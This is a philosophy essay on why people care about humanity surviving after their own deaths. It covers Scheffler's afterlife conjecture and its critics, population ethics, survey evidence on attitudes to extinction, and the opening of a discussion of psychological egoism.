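Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, accepts that people have reason to hope for a collective afterlife but questions what this hope shows about their values. Scheffler infers from people's dismay at the asteroid that they value things other than experiences, much as Nozick did from the experience machine. Cholbi points out that people might be dismayed because the last generation would see their projects fail and might watch their families die. Someone who thinks that only experiences have value can be horrified by this suffering, just as they can be horrified by what prisoners in Nazi camps suffered.

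Cholbi's point depends on whose experiences are in question, because the scenario is evidence against the view that only a person's *own* experiences matter to them, but not against the view that only experiences matter, whoever has them.

The last generation's suffering does not fully explain why the prospect of humanity's end would distress people. In the infertility scenario nobody need die early, and Scheffler supposes that robots could look after the last people in their old age. He still finds it incredible that anyone would contemplate the end of humanity calmly. Cholbi adds that death can be bad for people by depriving them of good experiences, but this fits the asteroid scenario better than infertility, which shortens nobody's life. Timmerman's explanation covers both. Most people expect humanity to have a long future with a great deal of happiness in it. If they learn that it won't,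 they learn that the world will contain much less good experience than they thought, which is bad news even if no existing person loses anything.

With this addition, the experientialist can explain the dismay, so Scheffler's scenarios do not refute the view that only experiences have value. But the explanation does not help Bob, the doubter who wanted to maximise his own utility. Someone distressed now because strangers will grieve after her death cares about what happens after it. If she is distressed for the strangers' sake, she also values them as ends.

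Cholbi makes a similar criticism of Scheffler's claim that people do not care only about consequences. Human extinction would end torture and genocide as well as love and joy, but according to Scheffler, few people would add up the good and the bad before deciding whether to be dismayed. Cholbi answers that a first reaction need not be final, and that people would certainly weigh consequences if they had to decide what to do. If environmental damage were so bad that later generations could only have lives barely worth living, no reasonable person would ignore this in deciding whether to create them.

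Cholbi adds that creating future people just to keep our own values alive might be a serious case of treating them merely as means. Someone who wants successors only to keep up his tradition might accept miserable ones, but someone who cares about them for their own sake may prefer that the tradition die out.

### What would keep its value

Scheffler admits several exceptions to the afterlife conjecture. People in an infertile world would still want relief from severe pain. Friendship would keep much of its importance and might even matter more as a comfort, although friends usually share outside interests that could lose their appeal. Games are a stranger exception. Putting a hotel on a Monopoly board matters only within the game. It is already pointless in any wider sense, so news of humanity's end cannot make it pointless.

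Frankfurt thinks that far more would be unaffected, including whatever people value for its own sake. Someone who plays the cello because she loves it seems to have no reason to stop. The philosopher Susan Wolf also thinks Scheffler is too gloomy. According to Timmerman, Wolf expects that people might realise they all faced the same situation and feel solidarity with people they would not otherwise have known.

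Timmerman's own example is Alice, an artist who is carving an ice sculpture for an exhibition that lasts one night. The sculpture will melt by dawn. No one will photograph it, and the guests will not discuss it with anyone else. Halfway through the carving, Alice learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much as she had expected. Timmerman thinks it would be misguided for her to now consider her work less valuable because the tradition of sculpture will die out.

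The example is convincing as he describes it, because nothing that Alice hoped to achieve that evening has changed. But it depends on the assumption that the guests will enjoy the sculpture as much as before, and Scheffler doubts such assumptions. He suggests that people may think of a good life as having a place in a chain of generations. If so, reading a novel or even eating an excellent meal might be less rewarding once people knew that the chain was about to end. This is the most speculative part of his case, and he offers it as a possibility. Someone could reject it and still accept what he says about cancer research.

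Timmerman argues that most jobs mainly benefit people who are already alive, and that people whose work does lose its point could find something else to do. A cancer researcher could switch to fighting global poverty, where she might save hundreds of lives. Demand for therapists would presumably rise. People would also no longer have to save natural resources for later generations. If they learned early enough that there would be no later generations, and society did not collapse, many of them could have lives at least as good as they had expected.

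Timmerman thinks people who had arranged their lives around having children could reasonably grieve in an infertile world, even if they later found other things that made them just as happy. He compares them to a family who study art for years before a trip to Paris, only for the Louvre to burn down the night before their visit. The family go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than if they had gone to the museum. They can be glad of this and still be sorry about the Louvre.

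This argument concerns how well people's own lives would go, and does not suggest that they could do without other people. The replacement projects that Timmerman recommends most strongly all help someone, and he accepts that there would be fewer such projects as the population shrank. He also assumes that how meaningful a project is depends partly on how much it benefits beings who matter morally. On that assumption, much of what is worth doing still requires other people, though they need not be born after one's death.

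### How far into the future the dependence reaches

DataPacRat wanted thinking beings to go on existing, and the 2008 blogger hoped humanity would have descendants billions of years from now. A cancer researcher's projects require humanity to survive for far less time. If people found a cure in 2080 and used it for the next 500 years, her work would have been thoroughly worthwhile, even if humanity then died out.

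Scheffler discusses this using a scene from *Annie Hall* in which nine-year-old Alvy Singer refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy might have a point if the end were due soon after the boy's own death. To stay calm, people apparently need humanity to last long after they die, but not forever. Scheffler is unsure whether there is any reason for this, but he guesses that people do not know how to fit such long stretches of time into their ordinary judgements about what matters.

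Many projects can succeed and do good only within a limited period, so their value does not depend on what happens much later. Traditions may need longer, since their followers often want them to continue indefinitely. But in general, dependence on later generations gives people a reason to care about the next few centuries and little reason to care about the year one billion. A wish about the very distant future has to rest on concern for the beings who would live then, or on some interest that extends that far.

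It is also unclear how much people value even the nearer generations. *Valuing the "afterlife"* (2023) begins with the observation that people's behaviour suggests they may value future generations very little compared with present ones. If Scheffler's argument were sound, it would give people a strong motive to deal with climate change and would support at least a limited form of longtermism, a view that gives great moral weight to the long-term future.

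Scheffler can partly explain why people don't act as though they depend on later generations as much as he thinks they do. People take the collective afterlife for granted, so they rarely notice that they rely on it, whereas they are well aware that they will die. He hopes that noticing this reliance would make them act. People can do something about climate change and nuclear weapons, which threaten the survival of others, but nobody can arrange to survive their own death.

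That may be optimistic. Most projects need later people to exist, and perhaps to have certain interests, but not to be well off. The mathematician needs a few people who can follow her proof, and they could do so on a hotter and poorer planet. She might depend heavily on later generations while doing nothing to improve their lives. Even if people's treatment of the environment shows how little they care about later generations' welfare, their projects may still depend on those generations' survival.

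### Comparing humanity's end with one's own

The claim that the survival of others matters more to us than our own rests on a comparison that may be unfair. In the actual world, people expect to die while humanity continues. The infertility scenario adds the end of humanity, so their dismay is a reaction to a second loss on top of the first.

Suppose a researcher's work is worth 10 to her if both she and humanity will go on indefinitely, 9 if she will die but humanity will go on, and 2 if both will come to an end. Her own death lowers its value by 1, and the end of humanity lowers it by a further 7. These figures leave out the case in which humanity ends and she goes on. If the work would be worth 2 in that case, it requires humanity's survival. If it would be worth 9, it requires only that *somebody* be there to finish it and benefit, and she could have been that person. Other people seem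 more important because we all already know that we ourselves will not be there.

Scheffler considers a related objection, that people who believe in a personal afterlife might lose less if humanity ended, because they expect to survive anyway. Perhaps, then, a person needs to believe in one kind of afterlife or the other to go on valuing things. He replies that this would still be surprising, because one would expect people who think death is the end, and badly want to live, to find their own death the greater threat. Yet many people without religious beliefs work hard, fall in love and generally live as though a great deal mattered. This part of his case relies on people we can observe rather than on an imaginary disaster. It shows that life need not seem pointless without a personal afterlife, but the effect of losing the collective one is still a guess.

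People also have their whole lives to get used to the idea of dying, whereas most of the characters in the novel grew up expecting humanity to continue. A man who had always believed he was immortal and learned the truth at forty might be just as shattered. Scheffler agrees that the shock would make a difference, but doubts that people who had always known they were the last generation would be unaffected. He thinks they might lack confidence in their activities from the beginning. This reply is weaker than his others, because people adapt to a great deal, and someone born into the last generation would not have built a career on the assumption that another would follow.

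Scheffler compares the two losses directly by offering a choice. You can die sooner, with humanity surviving long after you, or live longer as the only human being on Earth after everyone else dies at once. He would choose without hesitation to die sooner. He attributes this to his belief that almost nothing would matter in a world without other people, rather than to altruism, and he would rather everyone died, himself included, than live on alone.

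Kolodny suggested a better version, in which the alternative is to live to old age and have humanity perish only when you do. A wish to avoid loneliness cannot explain giving up years of life in this case, though a wish to protect one's own projects still could. To exclude that motive too, one could put the choice to an old woman who has finished everything she wanted to do and isn't counting on anyone to remember her. If she gave up her last two years so that humanity could continue, her choice would be hard to explain unless she cared about other people's future.

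A different suspicion is that people who care about the collective afterlife really want a kind of personal survival. Some of Scheffler's remarks encourage this suspicion. He thinks that people want to feel personally connected to the future, and that having friends who will outlive them helps them feel this way. The future then seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. People can get a similar comfort from belonging to a nation or a religious community that will outlast them. He denies that this comfort involves any false belief in survival. In his view, it only lets people think that if they *could* come back, they would feel at home.

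The comfort may still be largely about oneself, as with Herostratus's wish for people to remember him. This explanation fits some cases better than others. Suppose our cancer researcher learns that a rival's name will be on the cure and that nobody will remember hers. If she resigns, a wish to live on through her work was probably what kept her going, but if she goes on working just as hard, even if she is annoyed, it was not.

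### Reminders of death and the life of a nation

Psychologists have tested a version of the idea that people want to live on through something larger. Terror management theory holds that awareness of death conflicts with the desire to live, and that people cope by investing in a culture that offers immortality. That immortality can be literal, as in heaven, or symbolic, as when someone feels part of a nation that will outlast them. If the theory is right, reminding people of their own death should make them more likely to believe that their nation will last.

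Scott, Schimel and Sharp (2021) examined this prediction in six studies in *Long live A(me)rica!*. According to Dolan (2021), in *New study sheds light on the interplay between belief in an afterlife*, half of the 90 Canadian undergraduates in the first study wrote about their own death and half about dental pain, which is unpleasant but not deadly. All of them then estimated how long Canada would continue to exist, on a scale from 0 to "10,000 or more years". Among students who identified strongly with Canada, writing about their own death raised the estimate by an average of 2,382 years.

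The researchers repeated the study with another 116 Canadian undergraduates and found no evidence of a link. According to Dolan, this led them to explore the data further and to take account of whether people believed in a personal afterlife. Four later studies, with 1,012 Americans in total, found that a death reminder had the effect only among people who identified strongly with American culture and did not strongly believe in an afterlife.

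The abstract of the 2021 paper gives a different account, in which both Canadian studies are evidence that only people without a belief in an afterlife raised their estimates. Both accounts could be accurate if the researchers found this pattern by reanalyzing the Canadian data, but a pattern found after a prediction has failed is weaker evidence than one that was predicted. The later American studies are therefore stronger evidence. In them, Scott and colleagues found that general religiosity did not explain the effect, and a different measure of how long the culture would last gave a similar result. In the final study, people who were highly invested in their nation and did not believe in an afterlife were less anxious about death if they expected the nation to last longer.

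The lead researcher's master's thesis, *Awareness and Athanasia* (Scott, 2019), gives more reason for caution about the first result. It describes what seems to be an earlier version of the first study, with 102 students. The planned analysis tested whether the reminder had a larger effect on students who identified more strongly with Canada. The difference was in the predicted direction but was not statistically significant (p = .22). If there were no real effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 22% of the time.

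Scott then compared the students who identified most and least strongly with Canada, roughly the top and bottom thirds of the sample, 67 students in all. Among the strong identifiers, those who had written about death gave an average estimate of 6,520 years, against 3,187 for those who had written about dental pain. Among the weak identifiers, the two averages were almost the same. He also tried a fixed cut-off for strong identification from an earlier study and found a difference of 2,266 years among 57 students. Scott calls these analyses exploratory and warns that dividing people into groups this way can produce false positives.

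*Long live A(me)rica!* belongs to a large literature of experiments that remind people of death, and *Not so terrifying after all?* reports a set of failed attempts to replicate the effects the theory predicts. The finding here first appeared in a subgroup of Canadian students, failed to recur, and then returned among Americans with a particular combination of attitudes. It needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it.

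Even if the effect is real, the studies measured how long people thought their nation would last, not how much they wanted it to. A higher estimate after a reminder of death may well reflect a wish, but according to terror management theory, the wish is for part of oneself to outlast death, with the nation as the means. Asking the same people about a foreign country in which they had no stake would be more informative. If thinking about death made Canadians expect a longer future for Portugal too, the wish to live on through their own nation could not be the whole explanation.

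Another group of experiments comes closer to Scheffler's scenarios, because participants read an article about the end of the world. In five studies described by the psychology news site PsyPost, people who believed more strongly in an immortal soul agreed more with the article. This link remained in the last study, which had 74 participants, even though the end was set 50 to 200 years away so that it would not kill their friends, families or even likely grandchildren. In one of the studies, strong believers agreed less with the article if the researchers first prompted them to think about symbolic immortality.

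This fits Scheffler's worry that believing in a personal afterlife may reconcile people too easily to the disappearance of life on Earth. However, agreeing with an article that predicts the end of the world is different from not minding if the world ends. Some religions teach both that the soul is immortal and that the world will end, so their believers may find such an article more credible.

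## Particular people, humanity or any sapient life

Ana, the cancer researcher and DataPacRat all care about what happens after they die, but they care about different things. Ana's hopes are about a particular person, Ben. The cancer researcher needs humanity to last until somebody can use her cure. DataPacRat wanted "some sort of sapience" to carry on, whether human or not.

If a mother's two children die in an accident, the survival of eight billion other people does not console her. Her hopes were for those two children, and no number of strangers can fulfil them. If she had wished only for humanity to survive, their deaths would not have defeated that wish.

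Now suppose people stop having children and humanity dies out peacefully, while minds on another planet, or artificial minds on Earth, flourish for a million years. Everyone the mother loves lives out a full life, so her hopes for particular people may all come true. The wish for humanity to survive is not fulfilled, but DataPacRat's is.

The number of people could also stay the same while everyone a man has ever known disappears. This would be a catastrophe for him if it happened suddenly, but it also happens gradually as people die and others are born. In about 120 years almost everyone now alive will be dead, and the population may be just as large. Concern for particular people can therefore extend past one's own death, but not very far. Ana's concern for Ben covers the thirty years he will outlive her, and concern for a newborn great-grandchild might cover ninety. A wish about the year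 3012 has to be about whoever is alive then, because nobody can yet identify any of them.

### Valuing people without wanting more of them

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that valuing people as ends does not imply wanting there to be as many of them as possible. In his view, to value human life is mainly to respect the people who live it, which means seeing reasons not to kill them, to protect them and to want their lives to go well. These reasons concern people who have lives to protect. For example, Ana shows that she values Ben by visiting him in hospital, not by neglecting him to make two new friends.

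Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, cites Scanlon for the distinction between values that people should promote, by bringing about more of them, and values that people should respect, by protecting whatever has them. Someone who sees well-being only as something to promote will be as pleased to add a happy person to the world as to make an existing person happier by the same amount, but someone who respects persons need not be equally pleased by both.

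Many people share the intuition behind this. As Broome and Morton describe it in *The Value of a Person*, creating someone has no value of its own, however well her life would go. A couple who want a child have a reason to have one, but the reason comes from what they want. Broome gives an example from public policy. Safer roads save lives, and the people saved have descendants, whose combined well-being is usually far greater than that of the people saved. Yet nobody counts the descendants when deciding whether to improve a road.

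In his dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) explains the intuition by arguing that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existence. He compares having children to making promises. Someone who has made a promise has a reason to keep it, but nobody has a reason to make promises just to keep them.

The condition is that *somebody* exists, not that a particular person does. Frick compares two futures for three possible people, where the numbers stand for how well their lives go and Ω means that a person never exists:

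P = (5, 3, Ω)

Q = (5, Ω, 5)

He judges Q better than P, although they contain different people. So Ana can want whoever is alive in 2300 to be happy rather than miserable without wanting more people to be alive then. Her concern is conditional on those people existing, but it doesn't require her to be alive.

Broome came to think the intuition must be given up, partly because it is hard to say what "neutral" means in it. Suppose one person exists at level 5, and a second could exist at level 3 or level 5. If adding the second person is neutral, and "neutral" means "exactly as good as not adding anyone", then (5, 3) and (5, 5) are both exactly as good as (5, Ω), where the second person doesn't exist, and therefore as each other. But (5, 5) is clearly better than (5, 3). Frick prefers to say that the worlds with and without the extra person are "on a par", the philosopher Ruth Chang's term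 for things that can be compared although neither is better and they are not equal.

Broome objects that neutrality is "greedy", because adding a supposedly neutral person can offset a loss to someone else. In (5, Ω), the first person has wellbeing 5 and the second never exists. In (4, 5), the first person is worse off and the second exists with wellbeing 5. If adding the second person makes no difference, (4, 5) ought to be worse. But (4, 5) is plausibly better than (5, 3), which neutrality implies is not worse than (5, Ω), so (4, 5) can't be worse than (5, Ω). Frick replies that the neutrality intuition does not have to rule this out. Accepting this result is uncomfortable for anyone who wants to put existing people first, but it doesn't force them to say that more people are better.

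### The case for more good lives

Total utilitarians think that the world is better the more well-being it contains, so every additional happy life improves it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives of normal length. That is more than a million for each person now alive.

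On this view, a life has the same value whether it comes before or after one's own death. A good life in 3012 counts for as much as a good life today, and there may be so many later lives that together they matter more than anything in the present. The view therefore gives people more reason than most others do to care about what happens after they die.

However, it gives Ben no special place in that time. Nebel (2021) notes in *Conservatisms about the Valuable* that classical utilitarians think it can be right to end someone's worthwhile life in order to create a new one. If an equally happy stranger took Ben's place after Ana's death, and nobody suffered from the change, the total would be the same, but Ana would have lost what she hoped for.

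The total also doesn't measure how long humanity lasts. In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns sets out Frick's objection that, if the point of avoiding extinction is to create more happy people, many trillions of people living all at once and then dying out would be just as good as the same number living over a much longer period. Most people who hope humanity will survive want it to continue, and would be disappointed if all those people lived within a single century.

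Owen Clifton raises a different problem in a paper whose abstract Queen's University published. It seems to matter a great deal that humanity continues if its future is utopian, but not if its future is dystopian. Yet a large enough dystopia could contain more net happiness than a utopia. Someone who wants future people to have good lives, and not just a high total of happiness, therefore wants something that the utilitarian sum doesn't measure.

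### Keeping what already exists

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Cohen thinks an owner who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one treats the old statue as a mere container for beauty. In his view, the owner should have cared about the statue itself as well as how much beauty there was.

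Cohen describes two ways of caring about a thing itself. Someone may value it as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to them. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that includes the essay, calls these "particular" and "personal" value. Ana probably values Ben in both ways, since she can see, as anyone might, that he is worth caring about, and he is also her friend.

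Nebel agrees that people should not care about valuable things merely for the sake of their value, but he doubts that this gives a reason to keep every one of them. Nobody has a reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever, or needs to protect a pleasant sensation from being replaced by a slightly better one. Cohen's principle also favours whatever happens to exist now. If scholars found a valuable forgery of the lost second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* and could exchange it for the original, the principle would give them a reason to keep the forgery but none to recover the original.

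According to Nebel, Scheffler's version avoids some of these problems by tying the reason to people's attitudes. If people value something that is worth valuing, they have a reason to preserve it. Scheffler thinks that valuing involves attachment, and that people can be attached only to things they are acquainted with, and so only to things that exist. On this account, Ana can't yet value any of the people who will be alive in 2300, though she can value humanity and want it to include them.

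Nebel's own proposal limits the bias to things for which events can be good or bad, and bases it on concern for their good. This fits Ben well, because destroying him to make room for someone happier would be bad for him, whereas nothing is bad for a statue. The proposal is harder to apply to humanity. A slow decline in births need not be bad for any particular person, so the proposal would protect humanity only if something could be bad for the species without being bad for its members.

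### Preserving humanity for its own sake

Frick thinks that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake. *Why prevent human extinction?* (Fanciullo, 2024) explains Frick's argument that humanity has "final" value, like natural wonders, great works of art and cultures, and that the right response to this value includes being disposed to make sure that humanity survives. Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's list of what is special about humanity, which includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, and a sense of history.

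Valuing humanity gives people a reason to care about the distant future without requiring the largest possible population. Frick remarks that someone can cherish or protect a thing without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns finds this ambiguous. People can protect the Great Sphinx of Giza without building another, but human beings die, so humanity is more like a forest. Keeping a forest doesn't require planting a second one, but it does require replacing the trees. Respecting individual human beings would be compatible with letting the species die out. Preserving humanity requires new people, though it doesn't determine how many.

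The comparison with a forest also suggests a danger in valuing humanity, since a forester may care about the forest and hardly at all about any tree. Fanciullo asks what happens when the value of humanity conflicts with the welfare of the people in it. Extinction would surely be better than a future in which every life is miserable, but survival would presumably be better if every life were just barely worth living. Fanciullo imagines a series of futures in between, starting with one in which every life is barely *not* worth living and improving one life at a time.

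Suppose, for illustration, that there will be 100 future lives, each worth +1 or −1, that extinction has a value of 0, and that humanity's survival is worth 10 in itself. With 46 good lives and 54 bad ones, welfare comes to −8, but the total is +2:

46 − 54 + 10 = 2

Frick's view then implies that humanity should continue even though the lives in it are bad on balance. Someone who adds up only welfare avoids this result. A defender of Frick could say that humanity has its extra value only when the lives are good enough, but Fanciullo thinks any such cut-off will be arbitrary. *Human extinction and conditional value* (2025) finds that views on which humanity's value is conditional have advantages over views on which it is unconditional, but face a challenge of their own.

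Frick's partial answer is that humanity's value gives people a reason to want it to flourish and not just to "grimly soldier on". But if its flourishing consists in how people's lives go, much of the reason to preserve it seems to come from concern for those people. For someone who values persons as ends, it is more natural to start with that concern and derive the reason to preserve humanity from it.

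Others think the past gives us a reason to keep humanity going. Fanciullo describes a proposal by Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard that letting humanity die out would wrong earlier people who made grave sacrifices for later generations, because those sacrifices would no longer be worthwhile. *Unfinished Business* develops a related suggestion from Jonathan Bennett, that early extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business unfinished. Both are reasons to want successors, but mainly for what they would complete. Neither explains why anyone should want humanity to continue once the business is finished.

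Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that it does not matter, from an impersonal point of view, when humanity ends. He says it matters to people because they want successors who will think about them and their work. He considers this wish reasonable and thinks it can be central to a good life, though it can give way to other considerations, for example if the successors would suffer badly. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, finds the impersonal part of Lenman's argument convincing.

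In *A good exit*, Handfield also thinks that the main reasons to delay extinction are partial and will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. There may be impartial reasons too, but Handfield expects these will eventually favour ending the species sooner. The last generations may then face a conflict between what they want for their own kind and what would be best impartially.

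If Lenman is right, DataPacRat can't say that a universe without minds would be worse independently of anyone's point of view. But the question was why DataPacRat should care, and on Lenman's account people may care without that impersonal justification. His explanation fits DataPacRat's wish less well than it fits a wish for successors who remember us, because creatures that had never heard of humanity could fulfil DataPacRat's wish.

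### Successors who are not human

How much a person's hopes for humanity differ from DataPacRat's depends on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns argues that it can't just mean members of the species *Homo sapiens*, and gives three cases in which the species survives but humanity seems to be over. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can stay alive but can't rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In the third, every human life is wretched. People who worry about extinction would hardly be reassured if any of these happened instead.

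If reason, culture and flourishing are what matter, humanity might be able to continue without human beings. Bostrom defines humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Finneron-Burns reports that Toby Ord, who wrote a book on the risk of human extinction, would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans gave rise to. These definitions allow for conscious artificial intelligence and for uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers. But they seem to leave out aliens, so Bostrom's concern extends beyond the human species but not as far as DataPacRat's.

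Uploads could matter even to someone who cares only about particular people. Bostrom says that a successful upload would keep the original mind's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Ana's hopes for Ben could come true in a world with no living human bodies if his upload would also still be Ben, but not if it would only be a copy of him, however happy the copy was.

The philosopher Derek Shiller goes further than Bostrom, arguing that if artificial minds could have much better lives than human beings, people ought to bring about human extinction to free resources for those minds. His conclusion fits the view that more and better lives make the world better. Cohen's bias towards existing things counts against it, and so does Scanlon's respect for persons if anyone would have to be killed. If people stopped having children instead, respect for existing persons would be a much weaker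 objection, and the case for continuing would rest mainly on attachment to humanity.

Finneron-Burns defends that attachment. She concludes that humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and that it is no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to die out. To explain why the bodies matter, she draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. Which species makes scientific discoveries may not matter from the universe's point of view, but people feel a kinship with their own kind.

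Kinship is a good reason to prefer human successors, but other successors may still be better than none. A woman may badly want her own children to live in her house and still prefer strangers to an empty building. Similarly, someone could value human survival at 10, a universe of flourishing artificial minds at 6 and a universe without minds at 0. DataPacRat's wish is a similar ranking, with their own survival first.

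### How people judge human extinction

Schubert and colleagues tested which of these concerns people have by adapting a thought experiment by Parfit. They asked participants to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone who cares about human beings will rank these outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The researchers wanted to know which *difference* people thought was greater. The step from no deaths to 80% involves four times as many deaths as the step from 80% to 100%. But only the second step ends humanity, because survivors of the first could rebuild.

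The researchers ran the experiment with 1,251 British participants, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Some participants got the basic question, and others got one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. In the third, participants were reminded that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct, and in the fourth they were told that the future would be very long and extraordinarily good. The table gives the percentage who thought the step to extinction was the greater one, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

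| Version | British participants | Americans | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people do not usually see extinction as uniquely bad, because they focus on those who would die. In this section's terms, the basic question mostly brings out concern for existing people. The answers about zebras support this explanation, since few participants would have had strong feelings about individual zebras, and more of them gave weight to the loss of the species.

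The reminder contained little that participants could not have worked out for themselves, yet it roughly doubled the proportion who gave priority to preventing extinction. Many people apparently have some concern for humanity's long future but don't think of it unless someone brings it up. The utopian version had an even larger effect, which suggests that they care partly about how good later lives would be. But participants who saw that version also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been thinking of those instead.

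The sterilisation case is the most relevant to what people want after their own deaths because, as in Scheffler's infertility scenario, most of the loss would occur after the participants' lifetimes. The proportion doubled in Britain, but the American increase was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = .059). Even in this case, most participants thought that sterilising the first 80% made the greater difference. They may have been thinking of the people who would want children but be unable to have them.

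In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad. When Schubert and colleagues asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4, as one would expect if many people share the intuition that adding people is neutral. Respondents who thought an additional happy person improves the world were somewhat more likely to think extinction bad (r = 0.22), but that judgment was more strongly correlated with how good respondents expected the future to be (r = 0.51).

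### Extinction compared with other problems

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report similar attitudes from surveys they carried out between 2022 and 2024. They asked whether human extinction in the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. It would be bad according to 69% of one American sample (185 people), 66% of another (251) and 70% of a Chinese sample (143). Only 7% to 9% said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first two extend beyond the lives of people now alive.

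In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when Coleman and colleagues asked the second sample to rank eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

The median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, and the median Chinese estimate was 15%, so participants generally did not think it almost impossible. But the median answers to how likely it would have to be to deserve the highest priority were higher, at 30% for Americans and 40% for Chinese participants.

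In an experiment, researchers asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority. The median answer was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among the half who were first asked the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. Asking about the city first did not change how participants divided resources between preventing extinction and other issues. People's stated beliefs about how bad and how likely extinction is therefore seem to have little influence on the priority they give to preventing it.

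People who give a low ranking may still care about humanity's future but doubt that money spent on preventing extinction would achieve much. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine such doubts closely. They also did not study in detail how much priority people give to those already alive. Still, the ranking fits the answers about the two catastrophes. Most people want humanity to continue, but problems affecting people now alive usually seem more pressing to them.

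### Lives saved now and lives saved later

Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994) measured this preference in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, a survey of about 3,000 American households that asked people to choose between saving lives today and saving a larger number later. The median respondent valued saving one person today as much as saving six people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years.

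These figures may exaggerate how little people care about later lives. Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, found that people's answers depend heavily on how the question is asked, and that some versions show little or no preference for present lives. Someone may also choose the present programme without believing that later deaths matter less. They may expect later generations to find their own ways of saving people, or doubt that a promise to save lives in a century will be kept.

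Even taken at face value, the figures are hard to reconcile with a concern for others that ends at one's own death. Almost no adult expects to be alive in 100 years. If the median respondent's concern stopped at death, no number of lives saved then would match one life saved today, but 45 were enough. The value placed on later lives also falls more slowly as the delay grows. The number needed to match one present life grows sixfold over the first 25 years, but only by a further factor of 7.5 over the next 75.

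A median can obscure a minority who would not accept any number, and it combines answers from people who expect to die at very different times. Detecting a drop in concern at death would require comparing respondents by age. Among people whose concern ends at death, 70-year-olds should see far less point than 25-year-olds in saving lives 40 years from now.

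## Whether people value others as ends: egoism and the helping experiments

Most respondents in the American life-saving survey apparently put some value on people they will never meet. An egoist can accept this, since answering required no sacrifice and let respondents think well of themselves. A survey of what people prefer doesn't show why they prefer it, and settling whether anyone values others as ends requires finding out what people ultimately want.

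### What the egoist claims

Psychological egoism is the claim that every ultimate desire is for some good of one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* (revised March 2025) calls a desire ultimate if it does not arise from another desire combined with a belief about how to satisfy that other desire. Ultimate desires are therefore the same as terminal values.

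An egoist can accept that people want to help each other, provided this desire is always instrumental. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism*, Pam saves Jim from a burning office building. The egoist thinks she ultimately wanted something for herself, such as the good feeling of being a hero, even if she doesn't know it. Hedonism is a version of egoism in which people ultimately want only to have pleasure and avoid pain.

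Egoism would be false if anyone had even one ultimate desire for something other than their own well-being, and that desire need not be kind. Some people want their enemies to suffer, or want great works of art to survive, and they may want these things as ends in themselves. Refuting egoism would therefore not prove altruism, which in this debate is the claim that people sometimes have an ultimate desire for another person's well-being. Altruism in this sense does not require self-sacrifice.

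Egoism about motives also differs from the egoism about reasons in the Epicurean argument, the view that only a person's own good gives that person a reason to care. Moran (2025) points out in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons* that someone could hold this view about reasons and still admit that people often want things other than their own good. On that view, people who do so are being irrational.

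Egoism, the view that people always act for themselves, gets much of its appeal from the truism that people act on their own desires. In Moran's example, a person helps a stranger across the street because they want the stranger to get across safely. The egoist observes that the helper got what they wanted and concludes that they did it for their own satisfaction. This confuses the person who has the desire with what the desire is for.

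The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if self-interest means getting whatever one wants, egoism is trivially true, even of a soldier who gives up his life for his comrades. Bob's claim to maximise his own utility was trivial in the same way, if he meant utility in the economist's sense. But egoists mean to offer an empirical theory, one that observation could in principle refute.

### Butler's argument from pleasure

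Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century English bishop, tried to show that egoism could not be the whole truth about anyone. Butler, in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, points out that people enjoy eating food and do not enjoy swallowing stones. He explains the difference by an appetite for food that exists before the enjoyment. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People take pleasure in getting some things and not others.
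2. Getting a thing pleases someone only if that person already wanted it.
3. This earlier desire is for the thing itself, since without the desire there would be no pleasure to pursue.
4. Therefore, people want some things other than their own pleasure.

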